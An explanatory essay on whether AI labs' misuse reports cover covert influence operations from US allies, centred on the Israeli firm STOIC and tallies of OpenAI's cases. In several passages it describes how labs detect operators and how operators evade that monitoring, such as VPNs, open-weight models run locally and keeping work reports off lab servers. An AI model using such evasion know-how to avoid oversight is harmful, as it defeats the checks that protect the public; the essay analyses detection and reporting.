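# Should AI labs' misuse reports cover influence operations from allied democracies?

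## How a misuse report is made and where selection enters

AI developers such as OpenAI publish misuse reports, which describe the people they caught abusing their models and how the developers responded. Many cases involve covert political persuasion, known as influence operations, and most of the operations OpenAI names come from Russia, China and Iran. Should the labs report in the same way on operations that serve democratic allies of the United States?

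An influence operation is a deceptive effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI uses nearly this definition in both *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The deception lies in the hidden sponsor, and the material itself may be genuine. In the 2026 case, Russian operators promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet.

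Attribution is the judgment of who ran an operation and, separately, who ordered or paid for it. When a government, party or business hires a firm to run an operation, the firm is the operator and whoever hired it is the client.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Its *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2024 (Franklin, Hundley et al.) defines CIB as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central.

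OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, a Brookings Institution measure, to rate an operation's reach from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). The operator's nationality does not affect the rating. Activity on several platforms that never reaches authentic communities is rated 2, and stories that reach mainstream media are rated 4. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first 5 to a Russian operation in Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operation was rated so highly because a politician had responded publicly to one of the fakes.

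An allied democracy is a state with competitive elections that is a treaty ally or close security partner of the United States, where OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters. Israel qualifies only as a partner, because it has close military ties with the United States but no mutual defense treaty. Its US designation as a "major non-NATO ally" carries no promise to defend it. A private company in Israel is also separate from the Israeli government. A marketing firm in Tel Aviv may work for a ministry, a party, a foreign businessman or only for itself, and no one can tell which from its address.

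### Three duties that the debate merges

People who want labs to "cover" allied operations may want a lab to ban the accounts, publish the case, or name the client. A lab may ban accounts without ever mentioning them, or publish a careful case study without naming the client.

Meta's published cases from early 2024 varied in how much they disclosed about who was behind an operation. Franklin and colleagues recount that the company removed 1,326 Facebook accounts aimed at Moldova and Madagascar and published the case, but listed its origin as unknown. For a Croatian network, Meta reported links to individuals associated with the youth organization of the HDZ, the country's governing party. Croatia belongs to NATO, so Meta has at least once published an operation from a treaty ally and pointed toward the party that stood to gain. In the same document, Meta named STOIC, an Israeli firm, but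 no client.

The three duties also call for different evidence. To ban an account, a lab only has to be satisfied that the user broke a rule, and an OpenAI user can appeal. Publishing a report exposes the lab's reasoning to outsiders. Naming a client usually takes proof of an order or a payment, which seldom appears in chatbot conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an exception, in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described who was doing the work and for whom. Most hired firms presumably reveal less about their clients.

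### The written rules

As written, neither company's conduct rules depend on whose side an operation is on. Franklin and colleagues describe Meta's stated standard as judging "behavior, not content", regardless of who is responsible or whether they are foreign or domestic.

OpenAI's rules have much the same effect, though less directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit manipulating or deceiving people, impersonation, spam, political campaigning, lobbying and "foreign or domestic election interference", but do not use the phrase "influence operation". OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* adds that the limits on campaign messaging apply to all users and that astroturfing (faking grassroots support), including fake comments and testimonials, is prohibited. It defines campaigning as advocacy about a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.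 A covert campaign about a foreign war would often fall outside that definition, so OpenAI would have to rely on its broader bans on deception and impersonation.

Under the same OpenAI policy, anyone who wants to use the models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence needs the company's review and approval. OpenAI says it supports such uses where they "strengthen democratic governance", and it may grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its restrictions case by case. It does not list covert persuasion among the uses it might approve, nor does it expressly rule it out. An allied intelligence service can at least apply for approval, but it is hard to imagine a Russian one doing so.

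Another rule is explicitly based on geography. OpenAI supports access to ChatGPT only from certain countries. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Israel and nearly every member of NATO, but not Russia, China or Iran. It also includes Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Rwanda, so it is not a list of friendly democracies. In December 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* still warned that anyone who uses the company's services from an unsupported country may lose their account.

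Still, the access rule gives OpenAI a ground for banning operators in Russia that it lacks against users in allied states. An operator in Moscow breaks OpenAI's rules just by logging on, whereas OpenAI has to establish that an operator in Tel Aviv used the model deceptively. The rule does not simply raise the number of Russians caught, however. OpenAI stresses that operators in Russia hide their location with VPNs, services that route a connection through another country, and this makes them harder to find.

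### From first lead to published case

A misuse report begins when someone notices suspicious activity. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an operation it called "No Bell", which it began investigating after a lead from Meta. A single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, was writing posts and long articles about African politics. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Many of the articles ran on African news sites under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. The operation's name refers to an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned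 the Pages.

One account that writes mostly in English about African affairs hardly stands out among hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI might well have missed it without Meta's help. Such leads depend on who is looking and where. Franklin and colleagues report that Meta's own investigations found four of the six new networks in its report for early 2024: the Bangladeshi, Chinese and Iranian networks and one of unknown origin. The other two, from Croatia and Israel, were the only ones traced to allied democracies. Meta's inquiries into them began with research published by outside groups, the Croatian NGO Gong and DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington. Six cases prove little, but if the pattern held more widely, exposure of allied operations would depend heavily on whether some outside group had the money and language skills to look for them.

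Once they have a lead, investigators read what the accounts asked for and search the open internet for the output. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places OpenAI between the "upstream" providers of email and internet access and the "downstream" platforms where finished posts appear. OpenAI sees drafts that Meta never sees, but does not always know where they end up. From this position, it is more likely to catch careless operators. The Russians behind the Latin American operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their bosses, which helped get them caught, Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR. A disciplined operator would keep such reports off an American company's servers, or would use an open-weight model, which users can download and run without the developer seeing what they do. Commercial work also helps hide an operation. One Russian cluster produced both covert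 propaganda and advertisements for businesses, which OpenAI (2025) judged consistent with a company selling influence operations alongside ordinary marketing. In a supported country, a firm with that mix of work would look much like any other paying agency.

When OpenAI decides whether to ban an agency in a supported country over a batch of political comments, an investigator has to work out whether real supporters will post them under their own names or fake personas will. OpenAI may leave doubtful accounts open there that it would ban in Russia, where the access rule is enough to justify a ban.

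Attribution is slower and seldom complete. OpenAI bases its findings on small clues and hedges them with phrases such as "likely originated" and "very likely originated". It placed one set of accounts in mainland China partly because the users typed in simplified Chinese characters and kept mainland office hours. Such clues can indicate a country but rarely show who paid for the operation, even when it comes from an adversary. OpenAI told NPR that an Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but that it could not identify the firm. It named no specific threat actor in the Latin American case, though Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the company saw signs of a link to a Russian organization known as Politology or La Compania. When OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may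 have represented the Russian-promoted institute, it said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

At this point, companies get more outside help with some countries' operations than with others'. In Meta's report, Franklin and colleagues quoted the US Treasury when they wrote that the long-running Russian operation Doppelganger worked "at the direction of the Russian Presidential administration". The American government investigates Russian clients and publishes what it finds. It has much less reason to do this with a friendly government, so a company that looks for official confirmation will find it more often for adversaries, even if it applies the same standard of proof to every case.

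Companies then share what they know, and each disclosure makes the next one easier. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of Iranian web domains. OpenAI traced them to ChatGPT accounts, banned the accounts and told other companies, after which Meta tied an Instagram account from the same operation to an Iranian campaign it had disrupted in 2021. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a public report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had allowed it to recognize an actor it had already disrupted the year before. When operators come from countries that nobody has written about, companies have no earlier reports to work from. OpenAI also shared information on both of its October 2026 cases with the "relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny. If a suspect were working for an allied ministry, those authorities might include the ministry's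 own partners, who could be less eager to share useful information in return.

Companies publish only some of the cases they act on. Meta states that its report is "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements" and that it aims to share notable trends and investigations. OpenAI called the eleven case studies in its October 2024 report a sample, and it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year. It also wrote that it had published information on over 20 cases since January, so it may have left few unpublished, but the two figures are too imprecise to be sure. Both companies choose cases for their interest or variety rather than to form a representative set.

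A company's definitions also affect which operations get a case entry. Franklin and colleagues disclose that most of the inauthentic activity Meta had disrupted around European politics was domestic, including clusters in France, Germany, Poland and Italy, many of them linked to people around local campaigns or candidates. These clusters received a few bullet points but no case entries. Meta had classed them as plain "inauthentic behavior" because the people involved mostly boosted real politicians and made little effort to hide their identities from Meta. The distinction is defensible, but a tally of Meta's case entries for the quarter would include Croatia and omit four larger NATO members.

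A company's own interests may also influence which cases it reports. In June 2026 OpenAI devoted a report to two clusters of accounts that were probably Chinese. One spread complaints about data centers, and the other had ties to a network that was probably targeting OpenAI itself. The cases may deserve the attention, but OpenAI had a stake in them that it would not have in, say, a covert campaign about a Balkan mayoral race.

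The last step is writing the report. OpenAI sorts each case under actor, behavior and completions (the model's outputs), an adaptation of a framework used by the research firm Graphika, and usually adds a section on impact. That template would suit an operation from any country, but the introductions can be less neutral. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the company publishes to help others disrupt "foreign threat actors" and the advance of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A case about a public relations firm in Paris or Tel Aviv that ran fake accounts for a paying customer would fit poorly with that introduction, and an editor could drop it for that reason without considering alliances.

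## What OpenAI and Meta disclosed about STOIC

In May 2024, within a day of each other, OpenAI and Meta publicly named STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, as the operator of a network of fake accounts that aimed pro-Israel messages at Americans and Canadians. Outside researchers had been writing about the network for almost four months by then.

### How the network came to light

Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher, posted the first findings on X on February 2. Less than two weeks later, DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024) described more than 130 X accounts that targeted US politicians. The accounts amplified allegations that UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, employed Hamas members who had taken part in the October 2023 attack on Israel.

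In *Pro-Israeli Influence Network*, published on March 19, 2024, the Israeli watchdog group FakeReporter counted 449 fake profiles on X and 148 on Facebook. The profiles mainly targeted members of Congress, especially Black members, and linked to three invented outlets called Non-Agenda, The Moral Alliance and Unfold Magazine. The work was sloppy, with five X accounts sharing the name Keisha Thompson and some personas claiming a gender or ethnicity that did not match their photo. More than half of the core X accounts were created on September 25, 2023, 12 days before the Hamas attack. Operators can buy ready-made accounts in bulk, so the date does not prove that anyone planned the campaign before the war. Meta later concluded that the network probably bought accounts this way to replace those it kept losing on Facebook and Instagram.

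On March 28, DFRLab's *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024) described a second set of accounts, which promoted a supposed nonprofit called United Citizens for Canada. DFRLab suspected a link to the earlier accounts but could not prove it without the account data that Meta had. On May 29, Franklin and colleagues confirmed that both sets belonged to one operation and traced it to STOIC.

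Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one group. About 500 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group, and about 2,000 followed one or more of the Instagram accounts. These counts may overstate the network's real audience, since its operators had apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam. The personas included Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and real users often replied to their comments by calling them propaganda. Meta banned STOIC from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

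Meta did not publish the evidence that led it to STOIC, but publishing the name allowed others to test the attribution. FakeReporter's second *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* report (2024), dated June 5, started from a website called The Good Samaritan, which the network's fake accounts had begun to promote in April. A search for a sentence from that site turned up a web address named after The Moral Alliance. Four more websites shared its IP address, including the one for United Citizens for Canada and one that posed as an anarchist group and opposed a Palestinian state on the grounds that anarchists should oppose all states. The operators had also left their source code exposed, and it led to a GitHub account whose username resembled the name of STOIC's chief technology officer. The account held code labeled "stoico_back" and "farm_back", the second of which was a basic tool for creating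 and managing social media users. If the network had been banned without a public report, FakeReporter would have had no company name to match against that account.

The takedowns did not reach X, where many of the posts were still up in June. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) examined another group of accounts, at least 12 of which had promoted a website connected to STOIC. Forty-three accounts in the group last posted on May 28, the day before Meta's report came out. The operators may have been reacting to Meta's letter, but the date alone does not prove it.

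### What STOIC used the models for

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, published on May 30, 2024, covers five operations, including STOIC's, which OpenAI nicknamed "Zero Zeno" after the founder of Stoic philosophy and the network's low engagement. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that people in Israel were using to write web articles and social media comments in English and Hebrew. They also used the models to invent personas and short biographies for a given age, gender and location.

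Sometimes one fake account would start a conversation on Instagram or X and others in the network would reply, all with text from OpenAI's models. The profile pictures came from an older type of image generator, and sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post.

OpenAI reported that its models refused to give STOIC personal information about people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, the country's trade union federation. It mentioned no refusals to write comments or create personas. This is unsurprising, because a request for a short comment critical of Qatar looks the same whether the user plans to post it under a real name or an invented one.

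Most of the material related loosely to the war in Gaza. Besides the attacks on UNRWA, the network warned Canadians about "radical Islamists", accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. Other posts, in Hebrew, had little to do with the war and praised the Histadrut and its leaders. In May, during India's national election, the network began to criticize the ruling BJP and praise the opposition Congress party. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity within 24 hours. STOIC also seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana.

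The same accounts moved from one subject to another. In the first four days of May, one X account went from small talk to Canada to India. Many replies had nothing to do with the posts they answered, such as a complaint about Qatar "buying up" America under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

OpenAI placed the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. The network's Canadian YouTube channel had one video, with no views. OpenAI cautioned that the platforms had already disabled many accounts, so the engagement figures might be incomplete. A low rating is also less reassuring here than it would be for a campaign aimed at the general public. FakeReporter thought the network was trying to convince legislators that Americans widely supported Israel, and a few hundred comments in the right places might be enough for that purpose.

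### The ministry and the missing client

Neither company named a client, but the New York Times did on June 5. Its article, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs commissioned the campaign, set aside about $2 million and hired STOIC to run it. The ministry handles Israel's relations with Jews abroad. The Times relied on four unnamed current and former members of the ministry and on documents that included a message about the budget. It traced the campaign to October 2023, when Israeli tech startups received invitations to become "digital soldiers" for Israel. The targets included Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, and Senator Raphael Warnock.

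The ministry denied any involvement in the campaign or connection to STOIC. Huo (2024) reported in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* that the minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, called for an Israeli investigation. Haaretz also reported, citing its own sources and documents, that the ministry had paid for the campaign, although The Canadian Press said it had not independently verified either newspaper's account. The insiders and documents cited by the two newspapers are strong evidence that the ministry paid for the campaign, but they do not prove it.

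Even if the Times was right, the ministry's involvement explains only part of what OpenAI saw. A ministry for relations with Jews abroad has no obvious reason to praise the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, or to campaign against India's ruling party. The Histadrut told Calcalist that it had never hired STOIC, and a spokesman for the firm answered "No comment" (*Who's behind the Israeli startup blacklisted by Meta and OpenAI?*). STOIC may have had several clients, or it may have been producing samples to win new ones. If OpenAI had attributed the whole operation to the Israeli government, it would have gone beyond the evidence.

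### How STOIC's treatment compares

The table sets STOIC beside the other operations that OpenAI and Franklin and colleagues covered in the same two reports.

| Operation | Reported by | Banned | Firm, group or party named | State link named | Indicators listed | Impact rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC (Israel) | OpenAI | Accounts | STOIC | No | Four domains | 2 |
| Bad Grammar (Russia) | OpenAI | Accounts | No | No | No | 1 |
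| Doppelganger (Russia) | OpenAI | Accounts | No | No | Domains in the text only | 2 |
| Spamouflage (China) | OpenAI | Accounts | No | Police, citing the FBI and Meta | One domain | 2 |
| International Union of Virtual Media (Iran) | OpenAI | Accounts | The group itself | No | Two domains | 2 |
| STOIC (Israel) | Meta | Accounts and firm | STOIC | No | Yes | None |
| Croatian network | Meta | Accounts | Youth wing of the HDZ | Ruling party only | Yes | None |
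| Bangladeshi network | Meta | Accounts | Awami League and a nonprofit | Ruling party only | Yes | None |
| Networks from China, Iran and an unknown origin | Meta | Accounts | No | No | Yes | None |
| Doppelganger (Russia) | Meta | Accounts | Two Russian companies | Kremlin, citing the US Treasury | Yes | None |

OpenAI and Meta showed STOIC no visible favor in their bans or disclosures. STOIC's was the only case in which Meta reported a company-wide ban and a legal letter. OpenAI listed more web domains for STOIC than for any other operation in its report, and other investigators need such "indicators" to find the rest of a network. Both companies named the operator, whereas Meta named no one behind the new Chinese and Iranian networks it reported. Meta gave none of its cases a Breakout Scale rating, so the blank in STOIC's row is not a sign of special treatment.

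The companies linked only Spamouflage and Doppelganger to a state, and in both cases they could cite a US government finding. Doppelganger is the better comparison with STOIC because commercial firms ran it too. Meta attributed it to two Russian companies in December 2022, before the European Union sanctioned them in 2023 and the US Treasury did so in 2024. Meta therefore identified the contractors itself for both STOIC and Doppelganger, but its 2024 report relied on a quote from the Treasury for the Kremlin's role as Doppelganger's client.

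No comparable finding was available for STOIC when Meta and OpenAI published. The closest one came in June from the unit of Canada's foreign ministry that monitors foreign disinformation. According to the Toronto Star's *Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign* (2024), the unit had corroborated "elements" of the allegations but could not "decisively attribute" the campaign to a state. Canada raised its concerns directly with the Israeli government. The United States, whose legislators were the main targets, does not appear to have published a finding. In November, DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) still cited the Times, Haaretz and FakeReporter, rather than any government, for the link to the Israeli ministry.

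A platform can't easily fill this gap by itself. CyberScoop pointed out that Israel's market in influence-for-hire firms gives state clients some plausible deniability, and a contract between a ministry and a consultancy leaves no trace on Facebook. In their pages on Doppelganger, Franklin and colleagues asked governments to share what they know about how such campaigns organize their finances, and noted that for-hire groups keep working as long as their clients' goals remain. But they did not mention a client in their entry on STOIC, where Meta could have written that it did not know who had hired the firm.

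Meta tied the Croatian network to the ruling party's youth wing, which shows that it will embarrass an allied government's party when it has the evidence. The network's operators used 104 Facebook accounts and 39 Pages to praise the government and attack the opposition around national elections. But the case is a weaker guide to what Meta would do about an ally that paid a firm to influence the US Congress. The Croatian network addressed Croatians, and its operators seem to have been party activists rather than an outside contractor, so Meta could find the political connection by looking at who ran the accounts.

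### The wording and the later record

NBC Los Angeles (2024) quoted OpenAI as calling STOIC a "for-hire Israeli threat actor", and Calcalist used part of the phrase in its headline, *OpenAI cracks down on Israeli "for-hire threat actor" Stoic*. OpenAI's web page of May 30 does not contain the phrase, and its entry for STOIC includes the odd explanation "because technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". The missing phrase does not by itself show that OpenAI softened the page after publication.

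The difference between the two texts does not support that conclusion. The phrase that journalists quoted is the subheading of the STOIC case study in the full 39-page report, which OpenAI released alongside the web page, and copies of the report still contain it. OpenAI used "threat actor" for all five operations, so the label did not distinguish STOIC from the others. The explanation on the web page looks like a drafting note that someone forgot to delete. In the full report, a list of "operations" includes "a commercial company in Israel called STOIC", and an editor may have objected that a company is not an operation. The explanation is accurate in any case, because OpenAI had closed a cluster of accounts but, unlike Meta, had not announced a ban on the firm. Without a copy of the web page from its first day, no one can rule out a small edit, but an edit isn't needed to explain the wording.

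When OpenAI reissued the case study as a separate web page, *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), it kept the original account almost word for word, including STOIC's name, but dropped the "for-hire" subheading and called the campaign an "Israel-origin operation". OpenAI seems to have relabeled the whole series, since TechPulse, a feed of the company's posts, lists companion pages with "China-linked" and "Russian-linked" in their titles. For STOIC the new label is less informative, because "for-hire" at least indicated that there was probably a client. The new summary also describes the operation as previously unreported, although the case study below it credits DFRLab's earlier research.

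The separate page is dated May 1, 2024, but it must have gone up later, because it describes posts from as late as May 4 and refers to the May 30 report. OpenAI therefore returned to the case after its original disclosure, very possibly after the Times had reported on the ministry, and added nothing about a client. A September 2026 copy of the main web page does not mention the ministry either, and there is no sign that Meta ever added it to its own account of the case.

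This silence was reasonable in May 2024, when there was no published evidence about the client for either company to cite. It is harder to justify for a page that was still online two years later. OpenAI had repeated other people's attributions in its entry on Spamouflage, where it cited Meta and the FBI. A newspaper's unnamed sources are weaker evidence than an FBI finding, but OpenAI could have added a sentence attributing the claim to the Times and noting the ministry's denial.

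## Which countries the reports name, and what others found

OpenAI described at least 27 influence operations between May 2024 and October 2026. Russia, China and Iran account for 21. Only two clearly came from allied democracies, one run by STOIC and the other by a network of fake commenters in the Philippines.

These figures come from eight reports, from the one in which OpenAI covered STOIC to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. Each operation is listed under the country where OpenAI thought its operators were, regardless of the client or the nationality the operators claimed. The institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 said it "operates in Israel", according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, but it counts as Russian because the ChatGPT users promoting it were in Russia.

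An operation that returned after a ban counts again if OpenAI reported it again. The count excludes cyberattacks, scams and surveillance projects, but includes "VAGue Focus", a Chinese operation that mixed propaganda with offers to pay for information. In October 2024 OpenAI listed eight entries under covert influence operations, and the count excludes three of them: a hoax, a spam network and a case of abusive reporting. It also excludes the February 2025 update, in which OpenAI reported at least one more Chinese operation, "Sponsored Discontent".

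| OpenAI report | Russia | China | Iran | Allied democracies | Other, mixed or unassigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 (Israel) | 0 | 5 |
| October 2024 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 (Philippines) | 0 | 6 |
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| February 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| June 2026 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
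| October 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 27 |

The three adversaries account for 78% of the cases and the two allies for 7%. Other counting rules change these figures, but the adversaries still make up most of the cases. Two groups appear twice, the Iranian one in OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) and the Russian one in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024). Counting each group once leaves the adversaries with 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. Restoring the three dropped entries from October 2024 could lower their share to 70%.

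The count is least certain for two operations from the same report, "A2Z" and "Corrupt Comment", which the table lists without a country. If both came from allied democracies, the allied share would double to 15%. The third entry in that cell is a network that posted about Rwanda's election, which OpenAI later described as Rwanda-based. Rwanda is neither an adversary of the United States nor an allied democracy, so OpenAI does at least publish cases from outside the usual three countries.

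### The Philippine network and "Trolling Stone"

The Philippines has had a mutual defense treaty with the United States since 1951, which makes it a clearer example of an ally than Israel. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on an operation it called "High Five" and connected it to Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company. The operators gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, asked it to suggest themes for replies, and then had it write large batches of comments on each theme, usually of no more than ten words. Most of the comments praised President Bongbong Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte.

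Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels that the operation ran. On Facebook, accounts with almost no friends posted them under news stories. The operation posted several hundred comments on one story from the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but the story had about 23,000 comments in all, so few readers can have noticed them. OpenAI rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, the same as STOIC's operation.

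The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches that described their own campaign. OpenAI thought these were meant for a "presumed current client" and for future ones, but it did not name the client. Marcos stood to gain, but a wealthy supporter could have paid for the comments as easily as his government could.

"Trolling Stone", which OpenAI reported in February 2026, is harder to assign to one country. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and got its nickname by flooding the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* with complaints about an article on him. Parts of the operation very likely originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI linked the Pakistani part to a "for-hire actor". The user there asked ChatGPT for help following instructions that required each fake account to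 post 20 times a day.

"Trolling Stone" doesn't seem to have served any country's foreign policy. Most of its operators were outside Argentina, and the man they defended was a private defendant. A looser counting rule could still make it a third allied case, because Argentina is a democracy and, like Israel, a US-designated "major non-NATO ally". The operation reached further than STOIC's, and OpenAI rated it at the low end of 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles.

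OpenAI named the company in both of its allied cases, but it did not name the Pakistani contractor or the marketing company that seemed to be behind "Stop News". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also does not name the private Chinese technology company that likely employed the operators of one cluster. If OpenAI were protecting businesses in friendly countries, it would probably not name them while leaving out their Russian and Chinese counterparts.

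OpenAI has, however, said more about the Chinese company's clients than about STOIC's. It wrote that the Chinese company was likely working for provincial governments, and cited no US government finding for this. The operators had given ChatGPT their work reports to edit, which probably helped. In June 2025 OpenAI also repeated one user's claim to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and added that it had no independent evidence. So OpenAI is willing to publish an unproven link to a state as long as it labels the link as unproven. That weakens the case for leaving the Israeli ministry out of its later pages on STOIC, although the Chinese claim came from the user's own prompts and the Israeli one came from newspapers.

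### How OpenAI describes its purpose

OpenAI's definition of an influence operation has never depended on the type of government behind it, but the introductions to its reports have changed much more. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) described defending against "state-linked cyber actors and covert influence operations", which could describe any state. By February 2025, OpenAI was presenting its work as support for "U.S. and allied governments" against "adversaries and other malicious actors".

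In its February 2025 update, OpenAI also wrote of "building democratic AI" and of keeping AI tools from authoritarian regimes, and it repeated both aims in its June 2025 report. That report still listed influence operations as a separate item among abuses such as scams and child exploitation. In June 2026, OpenAI linked influence operations to authoritarian regimes, describing its mission as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from, among other things, covertly interfering in democratic societies. Two months later, OpenAI opened its report on the Russian-promoted institute with the plain definition again and did not mention regimes.

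So the change was not steady. The opening of the February 2026 report also has no such language, although the report's longest influence case is about Chinese law enforcement. The introductions also don't match the cases very well. OpenAI included the Philippine operation in a report that began with authoritarian regimes, while the August 2026 report had a neutral introduction followed by a single Russian case.

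In the summary of its June 2025 report, OpenAI did treat the Philippine case a little differently, writing of "comment spamming" from the Philippines but of "covert influence attempts" potentially linked with Russia and Iran. The case study itself is headed "Covert IO", the same label OpenAI gave the Russian one. "Comment spamming" fairly describes what the firm did, but someone reading only the summary would not learn that OpenAI had caught a political operation in an allied country.

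A more serious problem is that one heading in the October 2025 report, "authoritarian-linked abuses", excludes democracies. OpenAI used it for users with apparent links to the Chinese government who wanted help designing tools to monitor social media. If a police force in an allied democracy asked for the same tools, its request would not belong under that heading. The wording of OpenAI's category for influence operations has no such restriction, so the company could include allies in it.

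### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Three of the nine new networks in two of Meta's quarterly reports came from allied democracies, compared with two of 27 in OpenAI's reports. Meta's report for early 2024 covered six new networks, including one from Croatia and one from Israel. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 covered three, from China, Iran and Romania, which is a NATO member. Meta also reported a network based in the United States in 2024.

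Two quarters are too few to establish Meta's usual rate. Meta may also see many domestic operations that don't use an AI company's services. Someone who wants to fake support for a mayor in Romania needs accounts where Romanians discuss politics, which often means Facebook, but can write the posts without ChatGPT.

Google publishes a regular bulletin of the influence networks it removes from YouTube and its other services. In the second quarter of 2025, most of the removed accounts had links to China or Russia, but the bulletin also listed campaigns linked to Israel, Romania and Turkey. Google's January 2025 report on misuse of Gemini, its AI model, discussed influence operators only from Iran, China and Russia. Google may have had no Gemini cases from allied countries to report, since it can remove a YouTube channel for behavior that has nothing to do with AI.

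Anthropic's best-known case shows the limits of counting reports by country. In spring 2025 the company reported on an operation that sold influence as a service and used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like, share or comment on a post. The campaigns promoted or attacked European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, apparently for several clients. Anthropic named neither the clients nor the operator. It thought the work was consistent with state-backed campaigns but had not confirmed a link to any state.

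OpenAI later connected this operation to the actor behind "A2Z", one of the two cases in the table without a country. Although two labs have now caught the group, the public still can't tell whether any of its customers were in an allied democracy.

### BlackCore and IntelEye

In 2026, investigators outside the labs linked two more Israeli firms to networks of this kind. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, linked a firm called BlackCore to operations in France, New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo. The client is unknown. There may have been several, as there may have been with STOIC, because it seems unlikely that one customer would have an interest in all five places.

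The New York Times reported that IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran about 1,000 AI-driven accounts using DeepSeek, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. IntelEye says this was defensive research. Such research exists, and a security firm might well build fake accounts to learn how to detect them. The explanation would be more convincing if IntelEye kept the accounts in a closed test or told people what they were. If the accounts pushed political messages to real users who didn't know what they were, they would be hard to distinguish from an influence operation, even if the firm's purpose was research.

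Neither firm appears in the OpenAI cases in the table. IntelEye's absence is not evidence of favoritism, since OpenAI cannot see what a firm does with DeepSeek's model. Social media companies are better placed to act, because they can see how the accounts behave whichever model writes the posts.

An American lab can still learn about such an operation by accident. The Chinese law enforcement user in OpenAI's February 2026 report first asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described using DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, on local machines. OpenAI found out about this only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT for editing,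 and IntelEye would have had to make a similar mistake for an American lab to find out about it.

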